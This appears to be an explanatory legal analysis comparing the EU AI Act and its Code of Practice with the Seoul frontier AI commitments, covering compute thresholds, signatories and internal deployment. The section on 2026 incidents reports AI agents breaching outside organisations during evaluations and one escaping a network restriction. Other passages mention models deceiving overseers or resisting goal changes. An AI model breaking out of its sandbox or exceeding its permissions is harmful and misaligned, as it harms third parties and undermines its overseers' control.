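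Article 101 has a closed list of grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model for evaluation. Breaking the Code is not on the list. To fine a signatory for skipping one of the Code's measures, the Commission would have to show that the omission also infringed Article 53 or 55, or that the company had done something else on the list. The Commission therefore enforces the Act, using the Code as a guide to what the Act requires.

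The Commission can still question companies that sign the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the full Code, for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response.

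Supervision that concentrates on adherence to the Code has a weakness, because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in the same issue, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Their objection to unverified reporting would also apply to providers that stay outside the Code.

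### What a provider must show if it does not sign

A company that does not sign the Code still has all its duties under the Act. Article 53(4) requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", and Article 55(2) requires the same for models with systemic risk. Neither article describes what those means could be.

According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a provider outside the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its legal duties. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. Such a provider may also receive more requests, at any point in a model's life, for information and for access to its models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The Commission explains that it will know less about how the provider complies, so it will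 typically need more detail, including about later modifications to a model.

The Code influences what regulators expect even from companies that never agreed to it. In a gap analysis, a company that refused the Code, perhaps because it considers the measures excessive, has to explain itself against that same text measure by measure. The Act does not require this format, and the Commission offers it only as an example, so a provider could structure its case differently. But the officials reviewing that case would still know the Code well and have already judged it adequate.

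The code is voluntary to a degree. No provider has to sign it, and one with a convincing alternative complies with the law just as fully as a signatory. But the Commission has said in advance that the alternative takes more work and has a less predictable result. The arrangement is perhaps similar to the "mandatory self-regulation" that three governments proposed in November 2023, although their version would not have backed the code with binding statutory duties.

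A provider can also sign only some chapters of the code. It then loses the benefits of signing for the duties covered by the chapters it leaves out, and must demonstrate compliance with those duties in another way. The only partial adherence the Act provides for is in Article 56(7), which lets providers of models without systemic risk limit themselves to the duties in Article 53. The Commission goes further and lets a provider sign the Safety and Security chapter alone.

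### Where a Seoul pledge could count

No article of the AI Act mentions the Seoul commitments. A company cannot rely on them under Article 53(4) or 55(2), because those paragraphs refer to codes "within the meaning of Article 56", and the AI Office neither facilitated nor assessed the Seoul text. Under Article 101, the commitments that the Commission must consider when it sets a fine are those in codes under Article 56 and those that a provider offers during proceedings under Article 93. The Commission may weigh the gravity of an infringement, and a company's broken promise might come up there, but the article does not require the Commission to consider it.

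A Seoul pledge could still help a company indirectly in a few ways, most practically if the company has not signed the Code. The Act does not limit the form of "alternative adequate means", so such a company could submit the safety framework it wrote for Seoul, with records of how it applied the framework, as part of its case for compliance. This follows from the Act's wording, but the Act gives such a framework no special standing. The framework would also cover only some of the duties, so the company would need other evidence on incident reporting and copyright.

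Voluntary practice could also gain legal effect through Article 55, which sets "state of the art" as the standard for model evaluations. If most leading developers test their models in a certain way, the Commission could reasonably treat that practice as evidence of the state of the art. The Seoul pledge would be weak evidence because it records only what companies said they would do and names hardly any specific methods. Published test results and the companies' own frameworks would be far more useful.

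Consumer law offers a more direct route, at least on paper. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, deals expressly with traders who break a code of conduct by which they have undertaken to be bound. Such a breach can count as misleading consumers under the following conditions:

- the commitment is firm and capable of being verified, and not merely aspirational;
- the trader indicates in its commercial practice that the code binds it;
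- the breach is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.

Most of the Seoul undertakings would have trouble meeting the first condition. The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit was firm and easy to verify, but the promise to test "as appropriate" is neither, and the clause that lets companies' approaches "evolve" weakens the rest. The third condition would also be hard to meet, because a claimant would have to argue that ordinary people choose a chatbot partly for the developer's promises about severe risks. A company that buys access to a model could not use the Directive, which protects only consumers.

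American law has comparable general rules. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long used it against companies that broke published promises about privacy. Under Rule 10b-5, investors can sue over untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. American courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague or aspirational statements, so most of the Seoul text would again probably not support a claim. None of these laws refers to the Seoul commitments, and using them to enforce the commitments seems to be untested. They could apply to a company that falsely claimed to follow its framework, but they would not set a standard for how safe a model has to be.

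All this applies even more strongly to the Code, because signing it is also a public statement and its measures are more specific.

### Which Seoul companies signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first count of signatories, about 26, on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. The list does not include reasons for changes, but companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed some that did not provide their own models.

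The table compares the September 2026 list with the twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments. Four of them, Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI, joined after the summit.

| Seoul company | Home country | Code of Practice, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | United States | Signed in full |
| Cohere | Canada | Signed in full |
| Google | United States | Signed in full |
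| IBM | United States | Signed in full |
| Microsoft | United States | Signed in full |
| Mistral AI | France | Signed in full |
| OpenAI | United States | Signed in full |
| xAI | United States | Safety and Security chapter only |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Not listed |
| Inflection AI | United States | Not listed |
| Magic | United States | Not listed |
| Meta | United States | Not listed |
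| MiniMax | China | Not listed |
| Naver | South Korea | Not listed |
| NVIDIA | United States | Not listed |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Not listed |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Not listed |
| Zhipu.ai | China | Not listed |
| 01.AI | China | Not listed |

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories accepted at least the Code's safety chapter, and all nine are North American or French. No company from Asia or the Gulf signed, so the Code's signatories come from fewer regions than those of the Seoul pledge.

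A company's absence from the list does not show that it is breaking the law. A company that does not place a general-purpose model on the EU market has no duties as a provider and does not need the Code. Others may have models in the EU but prefer to demonstrate compliance in their own way, as the Act allows. The table shows which Seoul companies also took on the Code's legally relevant commitments, but not which of the others are complying with the law.

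Thirteen of the code's 21 full signatories, among them Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and ServiceNow, never joined the Seoul commitments. Many of them probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case only the transparency and copyright chapters are relevant to them.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also cited the European companies that had asked earlier that month for a two-year delay, and predicted that the rules would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe.

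Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit, because Article 55 does not mention a safety framework or risk tiers fixed in advance, and the Code calls for both. The official assessment of the Code does not really answer him, since the test under Article 56(6) is whether a code covers the duties in the Act, not whether it exceeds them. A better reply is that a provider that thinks a measure goes too far can decline to follow the Code and show that it complies with Article 55 in another way.

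His point about uncertainty is weaker, because much of the uncertainty comes from the Act's short, general wording, which applies to Meta whether or not it signs. By refusing, Meta gave up the only detailed list of measures the Commission had agreed to treat as adequate, and exposed itself to the extra questions the Commission had said it would ask companies that did not sign.

Meta had publicly promised to set thresholds and publish a framework when it joined the Seoul pledge fourteen months earlier, but it did not sign even the chapter of the Code closest to that promise. Kaplan's statement is consistent with two explanations. Meta may accept such commitments as long as no regulator can act on them, or it may have objected to particular measures in the Code that were not in the Seoul pledge.

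xAI drew the line in a different place. At the end of July 2025 it declared its support for AI safety and said it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, but it called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and described the copyright provisions as overreach. The European Commission responded with a note on its list of signatories: xAI will have to demonstrate compliance with the duties on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". The duty to have a copyright policy stands in Article 53 itself, so xAI escaped the Code's version of it and not the duty.

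xAI's choice is also some evidence, though from only one company, of what companies found objectionable. xAI accepted the chapter most like the Seoul commitments, with legal consequences attached, but did not accept the rest of the code, which has hardly any counterpart in those commitments.

The US government also objected. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, arguing against adopting the draft Code as it then stood. The drafters kept revising the text until July. When the final version came out, the members of the European Parliament who had led the work on the Act said that it kept the core protections despite intense lobbying and geopolitical tension. Most of the biggest American developers signed despite Washington's opposition. Six of the eleven American companies in the table, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the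 whole Code.

### The Signatory Taskforce and changes to the Code

Companies that sign the Code can also join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to help signatories apply the Code in the same way. Membership is optional, but BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* cites the Commission as saying that most signatories have joined. The Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members.

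Membership of the Taskforce may be one of the more valuable benefits of signing. The Code often uses words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and members can discuss their meaning with the regulator before any dispute arises. Non-signatories such as Meta have no seat, although the Commission may later compare their measures with the Code as the Taskforce has come to understand it. Civil society groups took part in the drafting but cannot be members either, because they are not signatories. Whether their exclusion matters depends on how far the discussions move from applying the Code consistently towards interpreting it more leniently, which outsiders will find hard to judge.

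The text of the Code can change as well. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews, and the European Commission has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. Technological developments, new risks or experience with the Act could lead to a formal update, and the Commission has left room for a faster procedure. The Commission will send any new text to the signatories and invite them to sign again.

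An update therefore does not bind existing signatories automatically. Neither Article 56 nor the Commission's answers settle what happens to a company that signed in 2025 and declines the new version, though it would presumably have a weaker claim to be following an adequate code once the Commission had assessed a newer one. Companies can thus refuse changes to their own promises, but less comfortably than under the Seoul text, which lets a company revise its approach and publish its reasons. If a signatory of the Code rejects a revision or withdraws altogether, Articles 53 and 55 still apply to it, and it has to persuade the Commission by other means that it complies.

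The Commission can also clarify the Code without amending it. In October 2026 its department for digital policy published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study interprets the Code as a lawyer would a statute, by its ordinary wording, context and purpose, and by general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set priorities and draw up a detailed checklist. The checklist is only a recommendation, but signatories can use it to anticipate what the AI Office may ask about.

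## Which models are covered, and from what moment

A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter promises to apply it to its models with systemic risk, and the AI Act determines which models those are. The Seoul commitments have their own test for frontier AI. The two tests cover many of the same models, but different parties apply them, and they take effect at different points in a model's life.

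### Two tests for the most advanced models

The Seoul test compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day and sets no numerical threshold. Each company applies the test to its own models, so a company that judges its newest model to be slightly less advanced than its rivals' can leave it outside the commitments without having to tell anyone. The standard also rises as the field advances. A model at the frontier in May 2024 was well behind it by 2026, although it could still do everything that had worried people in 2024.

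The AI Act starts from a similar idea but adds a threshold for training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

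The number measures the compute used to train a model, but the model's danger depends on what it can do. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but providers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it before the model exists, when there is nothing yet to test. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

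The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 training operations for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model above the threshold normally counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Narrow models are an exception, so one that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations. DLA Piper pointed out that the guidelines leave "significant generality" undefined, probably on purpose, so that the Commission can keep up with the technology.

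### The arithmetic of 10^25

A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values the model learns, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. The factor is six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

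Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 63% of the threshold compute, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations, more than three times the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach it with about 24 trillion tokens. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only that part counts in the formula, so their total parameter count can overstate their training compute.

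The formula covers the main training run, but the legal threshold applies to cumulative compute. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and the compute a provider uses to generate private training data with another model, even data it then discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100.

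Other compute stays out of the total:

- safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model;
- exploratory research from which people only learn lessons;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of a "parent" model whose abilities the provider transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

The exclusion for distillation may matter most. A provider could train a large model with far more than 10^25 operations, then use it to train a small one that is nearly as good at many tasks. The small model might stay below that threshold, because the provider counts only the compute used to generate the training data and train the small model.

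Providers may estimate compute from either their chip usage or the model's design, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The model in the first example would stay below the threshold even if the true figure were 30% higher, at 8.2 × 10^24, but a model with an estimate of 8 × 10^24 might already be over it.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers often learn this before the model reaches the threshold, because they reserve chips and plan large training runs well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits and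 explains how it arrived at it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking compute, because later training may push the model over.

The Seoul commitments have no equivalent. They do not oblige a company to announce that it has begun training a frontier model, although a company might choose to tell a government.

A provider can contest the presumption in its notification, but it bears the burden of proving that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks despite the compute used to train it. It could, for instance, cite benchmark results or forecasts that place the model well behind the leading ones. Its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers that such a model still poses systemic risks and that the safeguards are part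 of how the provider meets its duties. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission explains in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level and that it expects the level to rise. A provider whose new model is just above 10^25 operations could therefore have a better case in 2026 than in 2025 that the model lacks such capabilities, since the leading models have improved. The level required by the Act's underlying test thus rises over time, much as Seoul's does. But under the Act, a provider has to make the argument to a regulator and support it with evidence.

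The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. *Annex 13*, reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the model's capabilities (including its autonomy and access to tools), and how many businesses and people use it. A small distilled model could be a candidate if it has strong capabilities or a very wide reach.

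A provider designated in this way has the stricter duties from the moment the Commission informs it, and may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider was over the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate its model. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider can be fined for failing to notify.

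### How many models the threshold catches

In December 2024 the European Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank interface, Prović (2025) put the number of models over the threshold at about 33 in July 2025. According to the brief, the drafters meant the Code's strictest chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. Prović called the threshold a "crude proxy" that risks extending the strictest duties well beyond the frontier. Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, but the brief does not express the Commission's position.

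The two figures are closer than they look, because one counts models and the other counts providers. If each provider had three models above the threshold, 33 models would mean 11 providers, which is within the intended range. The stronger part of the criticism is that, as developers keep using more compute, more companies will cross a fixed threshold each year, including some whose models are nowhere near the best. The number above the threshold has almost certainly risen since July 2025, but there seems to be no reliable public count for 2026.

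As of 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text of Article 51, the Commission had not changed the threshold of 10^25. The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that could require a change. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware, however, makes compute cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold, and a regulator who wants to cover only the leaders would have to raise it.

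A single threshold cannot solve both problems. Recital 111 calls for benchmarks to supplement it and for indicators that are "strong predictors" of capabilities and risk. Until the Commission adopts such benchmarks, it can correct the threshold's errors only one model at a time, by ruling on providers' rebuttals and designating models itself.

### Open-weight models and companies that modify them

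Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. The Seoul commitments make no exception for these models. The Act's exemption from two Article 53 duties also frees non-EU providers from appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model has systemic risk.

Many models that developers call open would not qualify for the open-source exemption, even if they pose no systemic risk. The European Commission requires a licence that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence fails this test, as does one that requires companies with more than a certain number of users to ask for separate permission. Meta's licences for its Llama models have included such a requirement. Developers may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. They also lose the exemption if they make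 money from access to the model, for example by offering it only on their own platform and showing advertisements there.

For an open-weight model with systemic risk, the full duties apply throughout its life, but the provider can do much less after release. It cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to do nearly all of the useful risk assessment before release. The Commission can have a model recalled from the market, but that would not remove those copies either.

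Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that is more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or, by the same formula, further training on about five trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, a third of the legal threshold applies instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

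A modifier above the threshold takes on the Article 53 duties only for its own changes, such as the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the Article 55 duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today and calls the rule forward-looking.

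One objection is that compute is an even weaker guide to danger for modified models than for new ones. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes very little computation compared with building it, so a company that did this would fall far short of the one-third threshold. The guidelines partly answer this objection. The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should allow for them in its own assessment. For an open-weight model, that would include the likelihood that someone removes the safeguards.

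Under the guidelines, if a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the distribution and use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider. Without such an exclusion, the original developer is the provider, even if it first supplied the model outside the EU. The Seoul text has no comparable rules. Its signatories made promises about their own models but did not settle who is responsible when someone else changes one.

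### Models used before release, or never released

The Seoul promises to assess risks (undertaking I) and to stop if the risks are too high (undertaking IV) extend to development, so they cover even a frontier model that the company never releases. In this respect they reach further than the Act, because most of the Act's duties for model providers apply only once the provider places a model on the EU market.

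This difference matters because companies often use their best models internally first. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He also cites an estimate by the AI evaluation organisation METR that in early 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Companies use these internal models for programming and research, including work on the next generation of models. The worry is that if AI systems take over much of that work, AI capabilities could increase faster than people can understand or control them.

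#### The case that internal models are outside the Act

The narrow reading starts from Article 2, which applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Putting into service includes a company's own use of a system, but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market.

Two exclusions support the same conclusion. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out research and prototype models, and Article 2(8) exempts from the whole Act research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model is placed on the market. IAPP relies on both for its narrow reading.

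Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that those processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary otherwise favourable to the Code, accepts the narrow reading, which excludes models used only for internal research. It calls this exclusion "a crucial gap for loss-of-control scenarios", in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

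#### The case that the Act reaches them

Pistillo's main argument for the broad reading depends on treating a model used inside a company as part of an AI system. A model can do little by itself. To write code or run experiments, it needs software around it, access to tools and permission to use them, and together they form an AI system. A company that makes such a system available to its staff in the EU arguably puts it into service "for own use in the Union" (Article 3). Under another sentence of recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, makes the same argument.

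On this reading, the research exclusions are narrower than they look. Article 2(8) covers only work done before any deployment, including internal deployment, so it stops applying when staff begin to use the system. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". That exclusion does not cover a general-purpose model that the legal department also uses.

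What counts as scientific research is less clear. Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research, which becomes subject to the Act once the resulting system is in service. Pistillo draws the line by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. On this analogy, training a small model to have a known flaw, in order to study it, would be scientific research, but using a model to improve the training of the company's next product would not. But the choice of analogy largely determines the result. Pistillo acknowledges that EU data protection law treats scientific research much more broadly, including privately funded research and technological development. He also points out that some plainly scientific projects, such as the particle accelerator at CERN, are enormous.

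The broad reading has two further weaknesses. It depends on a recital, which cannot override an article, and it requires a connection to the EU. A Californian company that used an unreleased model only in California, and did not share the results with anyone in Europe, would have no system in service in the EU.

#### What recital 97 adds for models with systemic risk

After its sentence about purely internal processes, recital 97 states that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potential for serious harm. Together, the two sentences suggest an exemption for a company that uses a modest model to sort its own invoices, but none for the most powerful models. The word "relevant" leaves room for disagreement, however. On the narrow reading, no obligation is relevant until a model is on the market, and the same recital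 states that the duties should apply "once" that has happened.

The wording on a model's lifecycle also suggests that duties begin early. Recital 114 says providers should take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", which the European Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run, when a model acquires its general abilities. Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from a model's development. In practice, a company that plans to release a model has to start assessing risks during training, because it could hardly produce a proper assessment on release day otherwise. The wording doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases, and Pistillo warns against confusing that question with the question of when duties begin.

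Article 52 may be the best argument that the Act does not completely exclude research and development before release. It requires a provider to notify the Commission of a model that is still in training, or even before training starts, which would make little sense if the exclusion were complete. The Act therefore applies to development for at least one purpose, though the Commission's instructions on notification refer to models that a provider trains "with a view to" placing them on the market.

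The Commission takes a middle position in its guidelines. One of its examples treats a model as placed on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a product or service that others receive, or affects people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 exempts internal use that does neither. Pistillo shortens the example to a model "used for internal processes", which makes it seem to support the broad reading more than it does. A model that screens applicants for a job in Dublin would count because it affects their rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might count as essential to it. One that only runs experiments for a future model probably would not count, unless the sentence about systemic risk overrides the exemption.

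The Act seems to cover some, but not all, internal use of the most capable models. The case for coverage is weakest for pure research on a model the company has not released. The EU could have settled the question with a short provision. Pistillo points to California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

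The Code gives the AI Office some information about internal use in the meantime. A signatory's Model Report describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But a company submits a Model Report in connection with a release, so the information may arrive after months of internal use.

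### The incidents of 2026

Several security incidents in 2026 occurred while models were being evaluated or trained. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR published an independent investigation in August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has released, and one for internal use only. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot.

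None of these agents was serving a customer at the time. Whether the duties of Article 55 applied depends mainly on the status of the model:

| Model at the time of the incident | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| New version from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market | Duties apply if the Commission's definition of a model is right | Duties apply |
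| Unreleased, but already in use by staff in the EU | No duties, unless the use falls under the Commission's example of internal processes | Duties apply |
| Unreleased, and only in training or testing | No duties | No duties on Pistillo's version; duties if the systemic-risk sentence of recital 97 prevails |

The first row is the easiest because Article 2(8) excludes only testing "prior to" a model's placing on the market. It does not exempt tests of a model already on the market. If Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7 took place after its EU release, the breach happened within the lifecycle of a covered model.

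The second row could matter just as much, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. Companies often build several releases on one run, and an experimental version can be covered even if no customer has ever used it. The definition can also help providers, since a new version of a model from before August 2025 may share the older model's transition period.

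In the last row, Pistillo's broad reading and the narrow reading give the same result. He argues that the Act covers models a company deploys internally, but he accepts that it doesn't cover training and testing before that point. On both readings, the duties of Article 55 would therefore not apply to an agent that attacks another company during its first evaluation, even though the harm is entirely external. The best reply probably comes from recital 97, because a process that ends in someone else's computers is hard to describe as purely internal, and if the agent reached personal data, it may also have affected people's rights.

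The provider of a covered model had to assess and mitigate the risks that the incident revealed and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It probably also had to report the incident. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that causes certain kinds of actual harm, but the Commission reads the reporting duty more widely for general-purpose models, to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Its examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to another location. An attack by a model under test seems to qualify, although the Commission may have been thinking mainly of attacks on the model.

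The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 is easier to apply. If a company planned to release a model in the EU and the model's training had passed 10^25 operations, or was going to, the company should already have notified the Commission, whatever happened in the tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the Code, promising to assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle and to continue development only if those risks are acceptable. This makes it harder for them to argue that testing is outside the AI Office's remit, at least for models they meant to release. By late November the Commission had asked both companies about recent safety incidents. This suggests that it does not regard the matter as outside its remit, though asking questions does not amount to a finding that a duty applied.

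Both companies had also made the Seoul commitments, which covered the agents whether or not their models had been released, as long as the models were at the frontier. But these commitments were the only text that clearly applied to an unreleased model in its first tests, and they do not require companies to report incidents to anyone.

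## Risk thresholds and the promise to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in Seoul to set limits on risk in advance, and to stop if they could not keep a model within them. Undertakings II to V set out that promise. Commitments 1 to 5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter cover the same subjects in more detail, especially in Measures 4.1 and 4.2.

### Kinds of threshold

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes thresholds as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". Setting them in advance matters because a company that has already built a model and planned its launch has strong reasons to find the model safe.

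Capability thresholds are the most common kind. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is met if a model could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic effects. A company can test for a capability before release, but how much harm follows depends on who uses the model and what safeguards are in place.

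A second kind of threshold limits the estimated risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose that 1,000 groups a year would try to bring down a power grid, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000:

without the model: 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01 successful attacks a year

with the model: 1,000 × 0.00003 = 0.03 successful attacks a year

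The model adds 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years. If each attack did €10 billion of damage, the expected extra damage would be €200 million a year. A company could then compare that figure with a limit. But all these inputs are invented, and a real company would have to guess most of them too. If 10,000 groups were trying, the expected damage would be ten times larger.

An outcome threshold is defined by a particular catastrophe, such as a months-long blackout, and is crossed if the model would make that catastrophe possible. Meta's framework works roughly this way. This approach keeps the focus on the harm, but the company still has to judge what the model contributes, usually by testing its capabilities.

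Companies that signed the Seoul commitments may use any of these. The Code requires its signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities, and lets them add risk estimates, a model's tendencies or other suitable metrics.

### The two texts compared

The table quotes the Seoul text from AGORA and the Code's safety chapter from Samwald and colleagues.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Code of Practice |
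|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | II: the point where severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | Measure 4.1: "appropriate systemic risk tiers" that "are measurable" |
| Explaining the limit | II: "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" | Measure 4.1: signatories "describe and justify" their criteria |
| Finding and measuring the risk | II: "assess whether these thresholds have been breached" | Commitments 2 and 3: identify risks, then estimate "the probability and severity of harm" |
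| Watching a model approach the limit | II: "monitoring how close a model or system is" | Measure 1.2: "lighter-touch model evaluations" at set trigger points |
| Choosing safeguards | III: "how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" | Measure 5.1: safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" |
| Going ahead | IV: only if "residual risks would stay below the thresholds" | Measure 4.2: only if risks "are determined to be acceptable" |
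| Stopping | IV: "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Measure 4.2: do not release, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary" |
| Keeping up to date | V: "continually invest in advancing their ability" | Measure 1.3: keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art" |

The texts are similar enough that one document can serve for both. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on what company policies already shared.

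The Code has two requirements for planning ahead that the Seoul text does not. For each risk, a company must define at least one tier that the model has not reached, so it cannot run out of thresholds as its models improve. It must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier that its models have reached so far, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind that estimate.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for the possibility that tests missed some of a model's capabilities, that the model will later improve, or that people will find ways around its safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, companies must act even before the risks are unacceptable if it is reasonably foreseeable that they soon will be.

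The Seoul wording on stopping is blunter because it expressly includes abandoning a model. Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a signatory to continue with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable, so it also covers training. But the steps it lists are restricting a model's availability, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, and it does not set a point at which the signatory must abandon the model. However, the Code covers models already on sale, which Seoul undertaking IV does not expressly mention.

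### The four named risks

A Seoul company chooses which severe risks its framework covers. A signatory of the Code can add risks, but it must always assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The risk is that a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably, for instance because it deceives them or resists changes to its goals.
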